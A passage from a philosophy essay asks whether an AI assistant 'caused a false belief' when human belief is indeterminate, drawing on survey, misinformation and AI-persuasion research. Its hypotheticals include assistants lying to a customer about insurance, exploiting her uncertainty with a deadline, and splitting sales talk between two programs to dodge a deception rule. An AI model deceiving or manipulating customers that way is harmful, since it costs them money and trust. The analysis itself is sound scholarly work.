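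Zaller and Feldman (1992) offer another explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They think people hold many, sometimes conflicting, considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones are on their minds at the time. A woman might favour a new welfare programme after thinking about a sick neighbour and oppose it after thinking about her own tax bill. On this view, she had no single opinion to report, so her answers can differ without either being a reporting mistake.

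The evidence for this account is mixed. Jenke and King asked the same introductory question before the main question both times, so that the same considerations would be fresh in people's minds. They tried five such introductory questions, and people's answers were hardly any steadier. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) also found only modest support for the idea that supplying considerations in the question makes answers more stable. These results suggest that the preceding question isn't what makes most people change their answer. But other things can bring a consideration to mind, such as what the respondent was already thinking about.

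Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in people themselves. In one experiment, the only thing they told respondents about the candidates was that there was a three in four chance that Candidate A was better for them and the country. Respondents then voted for four offices. Choosing A every time gave them the best chance of being right, but 45 percent didn't do this. Across eight versions of the experiment, about half of respondents departed from the best strategy. Many may have been probability matching, which means choosing an option about as often as one thinks it is right.

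If people answer factual questions this way, their answers can vary even when their credence is settled. The uncertain Ana, whose credence is 0.7, would say "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent of the time. Asked twice, she would change her answer 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), close to the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. However, voting for four offices is not quite the same as answering one question four times, because some voters may have split their votes deliberately for balance.

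The same researchers also used webcams to track people's eyes as they read the same question twice, and measured how far apart the two paths were. They then filmed one person and played the recording to the eye tracker twice, so that any difference between the paths came from the equipment. That difference was 258 on their scale, compared with an average of 653 for 609 live respondents, so at least 60 percent of the variation came from the people. Respondents whose two paths differed more were also more likely to change their answer.

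This is good evidence that some of the variation comes from the person and not the measuring instrument. But it doesn't show whether the variation is in how she reads, what she remembers or what she believes. A representationalist could say that Ana has one stored belief and sometimes fails to retrieve it. A dispositionalist would count the tendency to say "no" one time in eight, with no excuse, as itself a small departure from the stereotype for believing.

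To tell a noisy answer from an unsettled belief, we would need to see what else changes when the answer changes. Suppose Ana says "no" the second time she is asked. If she would still deposit the same amount and give her brother the same advice, the "no" was probably a slip. If her plans and advice change with her answer, and change back when she next says "yes", the change is more than a reporting error, and she would resemble the divided Ana.

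### Reasoning from a retracted claim

Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, found that people often keep using a claim to explain things even after accepting that it was false. Sixty-one undergraduates read 13 short messages about a warehouse fire. Two groups read that oil paint and gas cylinders had been in a closet near a short circuit, and one of these groups later read that the closet had been empty. A third group read from the start that the closet was empty, but also read that a shop across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders.

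The students then answered questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?" Those who never saw a correction gave an average of 3.88 answers that fitted the story about flammable materials. Those who saw one gave 3.40, which was not significantly fewer, and the third group gave 1.13. Yet 80 percent of the corrected group recalled the correction. When the experimenters asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only eight of all the students (13.1 percent) blamed the materials.

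The corrected students look like good candidates for in-between belief. They could report that the closet was empty but still explained the explosions by what had supposedly been in it. A representationalist might say that they had stored two contradictory beliefs.

However, the questions asked what *could* have caused the explosions, so a student with no better idea might have mentioned gas cylinders without believing there were any. The scoring was also generous, since any mention of carelessness counted. In a second experiment, with 81 students, those who read about arson and never about flammable materials in the warehouse still gave, on average, 2.10 answers that the coder counted as fitting the flammable materials story.

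The second experiment also showed that the type of correction matters. Students who read only that the closet had been empty gave 4.14 such answers on average, while those who also read that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags gave 2.60. People seem to hold on to a retracted explanation partly because they have nothing to replace it with. But even the students who could blame the rags for the fire made an average of 3.25 direct references to the flammable materials, compared with 0.29 among students who had never read about those materials.

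*I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated a 1994 version of the study online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four explanations according to how plausible they found them. Those who had read the false claim and its correction gave the retracted explanation an average of 3.6 points per question, and those who had never read the false claim gave it 2.6. The two groups remembered the story about equally well. The difference in points was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 in the original study. With so few participants, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.08 to 1.29.

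Dividing points is more informative than counting mentions, because it shows roughly how much weight people give to the retracted claim. An average of 3.6 points out of ten is much less than most people would give an explanation they believed, and looks more like a slightly raised credence. But the average can also mislead, because it would still be about 3.6 if six participants in seven were unaffected and the seventh gave the retracted explanation all ten points.

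*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2019) reports an earlier online version with a control group that never read the original false claim but did read that a closet "reportedly" containing paint and gas had been empty. These people referred to the paint and gas as often as those who had first read the false claim. Connor Desai and Reimers still regarded this as continued influence, since even a denial introduces the idea. Laurent and colleagues object that the correction might have worked. Either way, counting references doesn't reliably distinguish people who believe a claim from people who have merely heard of it.

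Some participants may also have a settled belief that the correction was wrong. In an experiment by O'Rear and Radvansky (2020), people read that the passengers in a minibus accident were elderly, and then read a correction saying they were not. More than 40 percent of those who remembered the correction didn't believe it.

A better test would offer bets only to people who say they accept the correction. One ticket would pay if the closet contained paint, and another would pay if burning paint from the closet caused the smoke. The second can't pay unless the first does, so someone with a settled belief that there was no paint would pay little for either. If a participant would pay almost nothing for the first ticket but a good deal for the second, even after someone pointed out the connection, a single credence plus random error would describe her poorly.

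### The order of the questions

*Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* describes a December 2008 poll in which 78 percent of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country. The figure was 88 percent among people who had just answered whether they approved of President George W. Bush. The order of questions can evidently affect the answers.

Wang and colleagues (2014) think that such effects follow a rule from the mathematics of quantum theory, though they don't claim that the brain is a quantum computer. They represent a person's state of mind as an arrow, and each question as a pair of perpendicular lines, one for "yes" and one for "no". The closer the arrow is to a line, the more likely that answer is, and its probability is the square of the cosine of the angle between the arrow and the line. When the person answers, the arrow moves onto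 the line for that answer, so the first answer changes the starting point for the second question.

For example, let question A be whether Ana's bank is sound and question B be whether her product is insured. Suppose the "yes" line for B is 30 degrees from the "yes" line for A, and Ana's arrow is 45 degrees from the "yes" line for A, on the same side. If we ask B first, her arrow is 15 degrees from the "yes" line for B, so she says "yes" with probability 0.93. If we ask A first, she is equally likely to say "yes" or "no", and her arrow moves to the line for her answer. She then says "yes" to B with probability 0.75 if she said "yes" to A and 0.25 if she said "no", so her overall probability of saying "yes" to B is 0.5.

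Despite these large effects, the model predicts that the share of people who answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other should be the same in both orders. Wang and colleagues call this prediction the quantum question equality. After "yes" to A, the chance of "no" to B is 0.25, and after "no" to A, the chance of "yes" to B is also 0.25. So the chance of giving different answers is 0.25, wherever the arrow started. The same reasoning applies if we ask B first.

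According to the model, if reversing the order of two questions makes "yes" to A and "no" to B more common, it should make "no" to A and "yes" to B less common by the same amount. The researchers tested this prediction against 70 national surveys of between 651 and 3,006 people, which randomly assigned half of the respondents to each order. The prediction held up well. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) report in *Quantum Cognition* that the correlation between the two changes was −0.82. This result is impressive because the model had no adjustable numbers that the researchers could have used to make the prediction fit.

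The interpretation goes further than the equality. Before Ana answers, her arrow usually lies on neither line, a state physicists call a superposition. Wang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2013) write that "one cannot assume that psychological states are characterized by definite values" waiting for a measurement to register them. This is a stronger claim than saying Ana is unsure, because an unsure person can still have a definite credence. On this view, asking her the question helps create her answer.

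Busemeyer and Wang support this with an experiment in which people decided whether to attack or withdraw from faces that were probably "bad guys". Those who only made this decision attacked 69 percent of the time. Those who first had to say whether each face was good or bad attacked 59 percent of the time. If everyone had already silently judged each face good or bad, saying so aloud would seem unlikely to make a difference. But being asked to judge a face may also make people slow down and reconsider, which would change how often they attack even if they had already been judging the faces silently.

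The equality doesn't require superpositions either. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* derives it from models in which people sometimes repeat a choice, and reports that these models account for the surveys about as well as the quantum model does. Suppose 60 percent of people have a settled "yes" to A, 80 percent have a settled "yes" to B, and 30 percent have different answers to the two. Suppose also that one person in five, regardless of their views, repeats their first answer without considering the second question. Then there is an order effect, because 80 percent say "yes" to B when it comes first and 76 percent when it comes second. The share giving different answers is 24 percent (0.8 × 30) in both orders, so the equality holds exactly. Everyone in this example has settled beliefs, but some people misreport them.

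Asking A, then B, then A again looks like a more promising test. In the example with Ana's arrow, her answer to B moves the arrow off the line for A, and her second answer to A differs from the first with probability 0.375. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, 2014) points out that for many questions we expect people to repeat their first answer whatever they were asked in between, and that standard quantum theory can't account for both this repetition and order effects. *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2017) then reports trying the test on 325 people with 12 sets of issues, and concludes that answering B does make the second answer to A uncertain.

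Some people would change their answer to A even without a question that interacts with it, as Jenke and King's respondents did after a few filler questions. The quantum account is therefore supported only if people change their answers more often after a question that interacts with A than after one that doesn't. Even that wouldn't show that people had no definite belief beforehand. A question about Bush may remind people of things that make them more dissatisfied, in which case each person has a definite view before the reminder and a different one after it. Rowbottom's context-dependent credences would explain this without indeterminacy.

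Some researchers still reject this deflationary reading. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, from July 2026, maintains that order effects are "not biases to be corrected away" but evidence about the structure of judgment itself. Wang made a more modest claim to the news service Inside Science, that human judgment depends on context. The surveys support Wang's claim, but they don't favour superposition over the explanation that people have settled beliefs and a habit of repeating themselves.

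### Paying for correct answers

People may also give answers that they know, or suspect, are wrong. An American may express dislike of the president by saying that unemployment has risen, for example. John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015). In two experiments, they asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions whose answers made one party look good, and offered some participants small payments for correct answers. The payments reduced the gap between the parties' answers by more than half. When people could also earn a smaller sum for saying that they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80 percent.

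The obvious explanation is that partisans had settled beliefs all along but misreported them unless they were paid for correct answers. This fits the effect of the payments quite well, although money can also make people think harder, and they may then form a view they didn't have before.

Responses to the payment for "don't know" suggest that many partisans were not hiding a confident belief in either direction. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 cents and "don't know" earns 6. Someone who cares only about the money will answer if her confidence is above 0.6 and otherwise say "don't know". People who say "don't know" may well still have credences, even exact ones, so their choice is evidence of low confidence and not of indeterminacy.

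If payment reveals settled beliefs, people should give the same answers when they are paid again a month later. If their paid answers change as much as their unpaid ones did, payment has removed the cheerleading without revealing settled beliefs.

In *Measuring Misperceptions?* (2023), Matthew Graham asked people factual questions, had them say how certain they were, and asked again later. Even people who said they were 100 percent certain of a falsehood about climate change, vaccines or deaths from COVID-19 often gave a different answer the next time. Their answers were about as steady as those of people who were certain of falsehoods that nobody argues about, such as that lasers work by focusing sound waves. Graham thinks the confident false answers were mostly guesses based on mistaken reasoning, and that the less confident ones were close to blind guesses.

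Graham's results show that someone who gives a wrong answer and says she is certain may answer differently a few weeks later. This matters more for defining deception than the partisan gap does, because a researcher who wanted a clear case of false belief would naturally pick such a person. The results don't show that she had no belief at the time, since someone can sincerely believe the result of her own bad reasoning and reason differently a month later. We would want to know whether she would have acted on the first answer while she held it.

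### Before and after a conversation with an AI

Much of this research follows the pattern set by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and to rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. After a short conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argued against the theory, the average rating fell by about 20 percent, and it had not recovered two months later. The researchers also asked about intentions, such as unfollowing people who promote conspiracy theories, but these answers were also self-reports.

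A later experiment is much closer to deception. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. It was about as good at raising people's belief as at lowering it. A further conversation correcting the false claims reversed the increase.

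Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to one of 19 AI models about political issues and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The researchers contacted some of them again a month later, and 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained. The main outcome was what people said they agreed with, so the study doesn't show whether anyone voted or spent money differently.

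These experiments compare large groups, so they can establish an average effect even if each person's ratings are very noisy. Suppose random error shifts each rating by about 15 points (one standard deviation). The change between two ratings then has a standard deviation of about 21 points. With 1,000 people who talked to the model and 1,000 who didn't, the uncertainty in the average effect is about one point, so an effect of 10 points would be easy to detect. But even if the model had no effect, roughly one person in three would give a second rating at least 10 points higher than the first.

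A regulator could therefore prove that an assistant misleads its customers on average and still be unable to tell whether it misled Ana. Most of this difficulty comes from ordinary noise in her ratings. Averaging several ratings would reduce the noise, as long as answering repeatedly didn't change what she thought.

Random error can't explain why an effect fades, because it pushes ratings up as often as down and so leaves the average difference between the groups unchanged. If more than half of a difference disappears within a month, people have forgotten arguments or heard new ones, or part of the first effect was politeness towards the model they had just talked to. The effects of corrections from human fact-checkers may fade too. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, which followed 6,983 people in two experiments, found that fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, and notes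 that their influence often diminishes quickly.

The traditional definition of deception covers false beliefs that later fade, but not agreement given out of politeness, and we can't tell the two apart from a rating taken straight after the conversation. A choice that required the person to give something up, made without the assistant watching, would be better evidence of belief, especially if it matched a rating she gave a month later.

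### Which beliefs look settled?

Jenke and King compared how often people changed their answers when asked the same question twice, using 11 common survey questions. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, and about 26 percent changed their choice between two imaginary candidates. A long question asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale from tougher environmental regulation to less regulation, and 53 percent gave a different answer the second time. This figure isn't quite comparable with the others, because moving from 4 to 5 counts as a change, and people picking points at random would change 86 percent of the time. Even so, questions that took longer to answer generally had less stable answers.

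Attention also affects how stable people's answers are. People who took only two seconds to answer the question about candidates changed their answer about half the time, as they would if they were tossing a coin. The rate was about 22 percent for people who took ten seconds, and no lower for those who took longer. So some of the instability comes from carelessness, but a good deal remains among people who were trying.

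People's answers are steadiest on things they already know about themselves or have thought about often. Americans' answers to a single question about which party they identify with are about as stable as a scale that combines 25 questions on other subjects. When people instead have to work out what they think, as with an unfamiliar regulation, the cause of a fire they have just read about, or how a laser works, their answer depends on what comes to mind.

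However, people can give inconsistent answers and still have settled beliefs. Zaller later wrote that his best-known book had understated opinions that citizens "may not be able to articulate in response to survey prompts". A saver might avoid one bank for decades because she distrusts it and still give muddled answers to a questionnaire about it. Her belief would count as unsettled in the experiments, even though her conduct suggests it is settled.

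"This product is insured" resembles the questions people answer consistently, because it is short and concrete and Ana has a strong reason to care whether it is true. But it also resembles the claim about the closet, because she has only just heard it, from a single source, and she rarely thinks about the subject. If she had held the product for ten years and planned her retirement around it, there would be much less doubt that she believed it was insured. People often ask an assistant about a claim because it is new to them.

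## Is "caused a false belief" well defined when belief is indeterminate?

Saying that the assistant caused Ana to have a false belief means that she now believes something false and that she would not have believed it if the assistant had kept quiet. Either of these claims can be neither definitely true nor definitely false.

If there is no fact about whether the uncertain Ana believes that the product is insured, there is also no fact about whether the assistant caused her to believe it.

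Ana's neighbour Marta had seen an advertisement that hinted at insurance. Before she talked to the assistant, her credence that the product was insured was 0.7, she would have answered "yes" if asked, and she meant to deposit half her money. By the end of the conversation she is certain that it is insured, and she deposits everything. She now has a false belief on any account of belief. But the assistant created that belief only if she didn't already have it, and whether she did is unclear, because her earlier state was just like Ana's.

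The comparison can also be unclear for reasons unrelated to belief. Suppose that, without the lie, Marta would have tossed a coin to decide whether to ring the bank, which would have told her the truth. Some philosophers think there is no fact about how a coin would have landed if nobody tossed it. If they are right, there is no fact about whether Marta would have avoided the false belief, even if belief is defined exactly. Or suppose a second assistant was waiting to tell her the same lie. She would have believed it anyway, but the first assistant surely still deceived her. These problems concern causation in general, so what follows assumes that there was no second assistant and that it is clear what would have happened without the lie.

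### Nine possible changes

A sharpening of a vague word is one acceptable way of making it exact. Here are three possible sharpenings of "she believes the product is insured":

- **Verbal:** she sincerely answers "yes" when someone asks whether it is.
- **Credence:** her credence that it is insured is at least 0.9.
- **Reliance:** she relies on it fully, acting just as she would if she were certain.

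Suppose that, without the assistant, Ana would have said she didn't know, had a credence of 0.5, and deposited nothing until she found out. On the verbal sharpening, the assistant caused her to have a false belief. On the other two sharpenings it didn't, because her credence is only 0.7 and she kept back half her money.

We assume for now that these three sharpenings are the only ones. Someone clearly has a belief if she has it on every sharpening, and clearly lacks it if she has it on none. Otherwise it is indeterminate whether she has it. To decide whether an assistant caused a false belief, we check on each sharpening whether she has the belief and would have lacked it without the assistant. The table gives the result for each combination.

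| Without the assistant | With it: no belief | With it: indeterminate belief | With it: false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| No belief | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Indeterminate belief | No | Unclear or no | Unclear |
| False belief | No | No | No |

Ana goes from no belief to an indeterminate one, and Marta goes from an indeterminate belief to a false one. In both cases, it is unclear whether the assistant caused a false belief. It gave Ana the belief only on the verbal sharpening. It gave Marta the belief only on the credence and reliance sharpenings, because on the verbal one she already had it.

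It can be clear that an assistant didn't cause a false belief even when it is indeterminate whether the person holds that belief. Suppose a man firmly believed a newspaper's false report that the product was insured, and the assistant's clumsy sales talk made him doubt it. There may be no fact about whether he still believes it. But without the assistant he would have believed it on every sharpening, so the assistant clearly didn't cause the belief. The same is true when a person's belief is indeterminate both with and without the assistant, as long as there is no sharpening on which the person gained the belief.

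If an assistant distracts a customer who is about to read a correction to his false belief, the case belongs in the top row, where the verdict is "yes". The customer's belief never changed, but without the distraction he would no longer have held it.

### Three treatments of the unclear cases

Supervaluationists such as Kit Fine call a statement true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. This preserves ordinary logic. "Either Ana believes it or she doesn't" is true because it is true on every sharpening, although neither half is true by itself.

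We could turn this into a rule that someone counts as deceived only if she is deceived on every sharpening. Ana is deceived on only one of the three, so under this rule she does not count as deceived. The rule gives a verdict in every case, but it treats her the same as a customer who ignored the assistant. An assistant trained to make sales and penalised for deception under this rule would benefit from leaving all its customers in Ana's state, because it would avoid the penalty and a thousand half deposits bring in as much as five hundred full ones.

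The rule also gives a bad result when two assistants together mislead someone. Suppose another assistant wrote the advertisement that first misled Marta, who until then had no view about the insurance. On the verbal sharpening, the advertisement gave her the false belief, while on the other two, the conversation did. So on every sharpening one of the assistants gave her a false belief, but neither assistant did so on every sharpening. The rule therefore clears both, although together they took her from having no view to being certain of a falsehood. A company could exploit this by dividing its sales talk between two programs.

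Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of epistemicism, thinks that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't know. On his view, an exact number of hairs separates people who are bald from people who aren't. A word's meaning depends on how everyone uses it, in ways too complicated for anyone to trace, and slightly different usage would have put the boundary somewhere else. Someone who named the right number would therefore be right only by luck, which isn't enough for knowledge.

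If Williamson is right, the assistant either deceived Ana or didn't, though neither she nor an auditor could find out which. A definition of deception based on belief would then be precise without any added rule. Many philosophers find it incredible that the way we use words could make a credence of 0.8137 enough for belief when 0.8136 is not. Epistemicists reply that every alternative requires giving up part of ordinary logic or of our ordinary notion of truth, which they find harder to accept than a cutoff we can't know.

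Epistemicism is less helpful if an interpretivist is right that two interpretations of Ana can fit her equally well. Williamson explains why we can't tell where a word's boundary lies, but when two interpretations tie, nothing about Ana makes one better than the other, and a sharp meaning for "believes" wouldn't change that. An epistemicist could insist that one interpretation is always better by some undetectable margin, but that denies that ties occur.

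A third treatment lets deception come in degrees. If we count sharpenings, Ana is deceived to degree 1/3 and Marta to degree 2/3. This handles the two assistants well, since their shares of Marta's false belief add up to 1. Ana's degree of 1/3 measures how well the word "deceived" fits what happened to her, whereas her credence of 0.7 is how likely she thinks it is that the product is insured.

We could instead assign degrees of truth directly, as in fuzzy logic. If "Ana believes it" is true to degree 0.6, its denial is true to degree 0.4. Under the usual rule, two statements joined by "and" are together true to the lower of their two degrees, so "Ana believes it and doesn't believe it" is true to degree 0.4, which is too high for a contradiction. Counting sharpenings avoids this problem because a contradiction is false on every sharpening.

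Treating deception as a matter of degree works for a regulator who can set a fine in proportion to it. But a court that has to find for one side or the other would need a cut-off, which is as hard to justify as a threshold for belief.

### Before and after

Whichever treatment we choose, we have to apply the same sharpening to both states we compare. Suppose the assistant chats with Ana's brother about the weather, and nothing about his view of the product changes. Before and after the chat, he would say that the product is insured, and his credence that it is insured is 0.7. If we judge his earlier state by the credence sharpening and his later state by the verbal one, he goes from lacking a false belief to having one, and we wrongly conclude that the chat caused it.

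Mixing the standards in the opposite order is just as bad. Suppose the assistant raises a customer's credence from 0.7 to 0.85, and he would have said "yes" all along. If we judge his earlier belief by his words and his later belief by the credence sharpening, we have to conclude that the assistant removed a false belief, even though it made him more confident in the false claim.

A researcher could accidentally change the criterion for belief between measurements by asking people what they think before a conversation and watching what they do with their money afterwards. Some of the difference would come from the conversation and some from the change of criterion. A control group that took the same two measurements without talking to the assistant would show how much the change of criterion contributes on average.

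Sticking to one sharpening at a time also explains how Ana can clearly have moved closer to a false belief even though it isn't clear that she has one. A man who loses a thousand hairs becomes balder, even if there is no fact about whether he is bald. Ana went from "I don't know" to "yes", from a credence of 0.5 to 0.7, and from depositing nothing to depositing half. She is closer to the false belief on all three sharpenings, and on the verbal one she now has it.

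Even this comparison isn't always clear. A pushier assistant might get a customer to say "yes" but also make him suspicious, so that he deposits a quarter of his money instead of the half he had planned. His answer suggests he has moved closer to the false belief, while his deposit suggests he has moved further from it. A definition based on movement toward a false belief would therefore leave some cases undecided, and it would count tiny shifts as deception, as definitions based on accuracy do.

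### Which sharpenings are acceptable?

The list of three sharpenings was too simple, since the credence sharpening could just as well require 0.85 as 0.9. Suppose a threshold of 0.55 is clearly too low to be an acceptable sharpening of "believes", and 0.999 is clearly too high. The acceptable thresholds lie somewhere in between, but it isn't clear where they start or stop.

Suppose a customer says "yes", deposits everything without hesitation, and has a credence of 0.93. If the highest acceptable threshold is 0.92, she has the belief on every sharpening. If it is 0.94, she lacks the belief on some sharpenings, so her belief is indeterminate. If there is no fact about what the highest acceptable threshold is, there is no fact about whether her belief is indeterminate. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and Schwitzgebel gave the same warning about the border between believing and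 being in between.

This is a serious objection to the rule that someone counts as deceived only if she is deceived on every acceptable sharpening. The rule seemed to settle every case only because we had fixed the list of acceptable sharpenings. Requiring that a person be *clearly* deceived on every *clearly* acceptable sharpening raises the same question about "clearly".

Degrees of deception depend on the list of sharpenings too. If we add a fourth sharpening, on which a credence above 0.5 is enough for belief, Ana is deceived on two out of four, and her degree rises from 1/3 to 1/2 even though nothing about her has changed. Giving the sharpenings different weights would also change the degree, and it is hard to see what would make one set of weights correct.

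Epistemicists can answer the objection, because they think "acceptable" also has a sharp but unknowable boundary. Anyone else can avoid the objection by stipulating a list, provided each item on it is exact. The three items above aren't exact, because "I suppose so" may or may not count as a sincere "yes", and there may be no fact about exactly what Ana would do if she were certain.

### People left confused

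Perhaps the trouble comes from requiring a false belief at all. In *Deception and the Nature of Truth*, Michael Lynch (2009; not the Lynch who wrote about self-deception) gives the example of a shell game. A con man puts a penny under one of three shells and moves them around, distracting you with his hands so that you lose track. Lynch thinks he has deceived you, even though you end up confused and guessing, with no false belief that the penny is under a particular shell. If you bet $10 at even odds and guess at random, you win one time in three, so the con man makes an average of $3.33 a game.

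Lynch concludes that a deceiver need only cause someone to fail to believe what is true. He adds that deception is always about a particular matter. If you wrongly think Guinevere hates you, and a love letter forged in her name leads you to believe, correctly, that she loves you, the forger has deceived you about who wrote the letter but not about her feelings. So X deceives Y about a matter only if X willfully causes Y to fail to believe the truth about that matter. "Willfully" means that X acts from a motive, which may be unconscious. Lynch thinks there are good reasons to treat this condition as sufficient too, and he sums up deception as "willful ignorance", counting error as a kind of ignorance.

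On Lynch's account, Ana's outcome is clear because she fails to believe the truth, that the product is uninsured, on all three sharpenings. She wouldn't say that it is uninsured, her credence that it is uninsured is only 0.3, and she doesn't act as if she were certain of it. We therefore don't have to decide whether she believes that it is insured.

But the comparison then gives the wrong result. Without the assistant, she would have had no view, so she wouldn't have believed the truth either. If causing something means making a difference to it, the assistant didn't cause her failure to believe the truth. The same goes for a stranger who knew nothing about the product until the assistant completely convinced him that it was insured. He is clearly a victim, but the condition excludes him if he would otherwise have stayed ignorant.

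Lynch could reply that the stranger's failure to believe the truth now has a new cause, the lie. Or he could use another of his definitions, which says that deceiving someone means willfully causing them to be in a state of ignorance *or* error. That would include the stranger, because the assistant moved him from ignorance into error. But being in error about the insurance means having a false belief about it, so Ana's case would be as unclear as before.

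Treating Lynch's condition as sufficient would also make too many people deceivers. A doctor who keeps a patient's diagnosis from a nosy neighbour willfully causes the neighbour to remain ignorant of it, but we would normally call that keeping a secret rather than deceiving.

The shell game doesn't clearly refute the traditional definition either. As Lynch says, the game looks easy but isn't. A player who thinks she can find the penny by watching closely has a false belief about the game, and the con man meant her to have it. A defender of the traditional definition can say that he deceived her about how easy the game is and only confused her about where the penny was. This distinction matters when auditing an assistant, because a customer who is confused about insurance may still have a definite false belief about how helpful the assistant is being.

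### Deception under uncertainty

Other philosophers look at how the deceiver influences the victim. In *Manipulation and Deception*, Cohen (2017) identifies a kind of manipulation that causes false beliefs without being deceptive, which makes deception narrower than the traditional definition implies. Krstić and Saville (2019) reply in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation* that Cohen's accounts of both manipulation and deception are wrong. They argue that a deceiver needn't add a false premise to an uncertain victim's reasoning, but must manipulate her response. Some manipulation works by using a person's reasoning instead of interfering with it. They conclude that deception under uncertainty must be covert manipulation.

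A variation on Ana's case shows why someone might want such a definition. Suppose the assistant never claims that the product is insured. It knows that Ana has a credence of 0.5 and would normally call the bank to check. After the bank has closed, it truthfully tells her that the interest rate on offer will drop at midnight. Ana reasons correctly that waiting would cost her money, and deposits half her savings. Her credence is still 0.5, and if asked whether the product is insured, she would say she didn't know. She has no false belief about the insurance on any of the three sharpenings, yet the assistant has used her uncertainty to get her money.

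This isn't obviously deception. Many people would call it pressure, especially if the deadline is real. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* argues that deception and manipulation can each occur without the other.

Even if Krstić and Saville are right, their account doesn't avoid indeterminate belief. Manipulation is presumably covert only if the person doesn't realise what is happening. Suppose Ana has a nagging suspicion that the assistant mentioned the deadline to rush her. She would say so if a friend asked, but she doesn't think about it while filling in the form. There may then be no clear answer to whether she realised what the assistant was doing, for the same reasons that it may be unclear whether she believes the product is insured.

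### Settling on a false answer

In *Inquiry and deception*, Yasha Sapir and Brian Haas (2026) take nearly the opposite view from Lynch. They propose that victims of deception settle on a false answer to a question. This fits the idea that sceptical people are harder to deceive. It would also explain why it sounds odd to say that someone is both deceived and inquiring, as in "Ana is deceived about whether the product is insured, and she is still trying to find out whether it is". They advise anyone who wants to avoid being duped to keep inquiring and not settle.

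The detail missing from the description of the uncertain Ana might be whether she has settled the question. Two people can both have a credence of 0.7 while only one of them still regards the question as open and goes on wondering about it.

Friedman (2019), in *Inquiry and Belief*, explains that having a question open requires an attitude directed at it, such as curiosity or wondering, with the aim of resolving it. Doing what inquirers do isn't enough, because an actor preparing for a role could follow a detective around and copy everything she did without caring who robbed the bank.

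Friedman illustrates this with the fictional detective Inspector Morse. In one version, Morse has murdered a doctor and questions witnesses only to avoid suspicion. In another, an enemy has planted false memories and evidence that convince Morse he did it, so he questions witnesses for the same reason. In both versions, it seems wrong to describe him as curious about who killed the doctor. Friedman concludes that full belief helps to settle a question, whether or not the belief is true, and argues that a degree of belief can't play the same role.

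The settling proposal has an advantage over the threshold view in lottery cases. Someone who is 99 percent confident that her ticket will lose can keep wondering until the draw whether it will win, so she hasn't settled on the answer that it will lose. A truthful description of a fair lottery therefore doesn't lead listeners to settle on a falsehood about the winning ticket.

It also changes what we should look for in Ana's conduct. She asked her brother to check the insurance, and whether that counts as inquiry depends on why she asked. If she is waiting for his answer, the question is still open for her, and the assistant hasn't deceived her about it, at least so far. If she has made up her mind and thinks people should check such things for themselves, her message isn't evidence that the question is still open for her.

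Settling on an answer may be no more determinate than believing it. If the two are the same, the proposal only restates the traditional definition, and every unclear case stays unclear. But Sapir, at least, has a reason to separate them. Sapir and van Elswyk (2021), in *Hedging and the ignorance norm on inquiry*, argue that only knowing the answer to a question is incompatible with wondering about it, and that weaker states such as belief are compatible with wondering. People do seem to double-check whether they turned off the stove even when they believe they did.

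Separating the two makes the proposal more interesting but also more doubtful. Suppose a customer has a credence of 0.95 that the product is insured, tells her friends that it is, and has deposited all her money. But she worries, and every week she checks the bank's insurance status on a website that the assistant's maker has falsified. She seems to have a false belief on all three sharpenings. Because she is still inquiring, though, the settling proposal implies that nobody has deceived her about the insurance, which seems wrong. A defender could reply that she settles the question each week and reopens it the next.

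It can also be unclear whether someone has settled a question. Ana might count as having settled it when she stops wondering about it, when she has no plans to find out more, or when she takes the answer for granted in her planning. She may have stopped wondering and have no plans to ring the bank herself, but still keep half her money back in case her brother finds something. She then meets the first two criteria but not the third, in much the same way as she meets some sharpenings of "believes" but not others. A question can also be settled for one purpose but not another, as when someone is sure enough to risk her holiday money but would want to check again before risking her pension.

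Even when a person has clearly stopped inquiring, we need to know which answer, if any, she settled on. Whitcomb (2026), in *Inquiry*, surveys rival views of what inquiry aims at, and notes that many authors have tied its aim to the conditions under which it is settled. Charles Peirce thought inquiry aims at settled belief. Descartes thought it aims at a kind of certainty, which is much more demanding. Sextus Empiricus thought it aims at tranquillity, which people reach by suspending judgment and accepting that they can't resolve the question. So Ana could stop inquiring without having any answer.

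She could also have settled on "it is probably insured". If that means her evidence favours insurance, it may well be true, because her only evidence is what the assistant told her. If she settled on "it is insured", her answer is false. Her "yes" and her half deposit fit either answer, and there may be no fact about which one she settled on.

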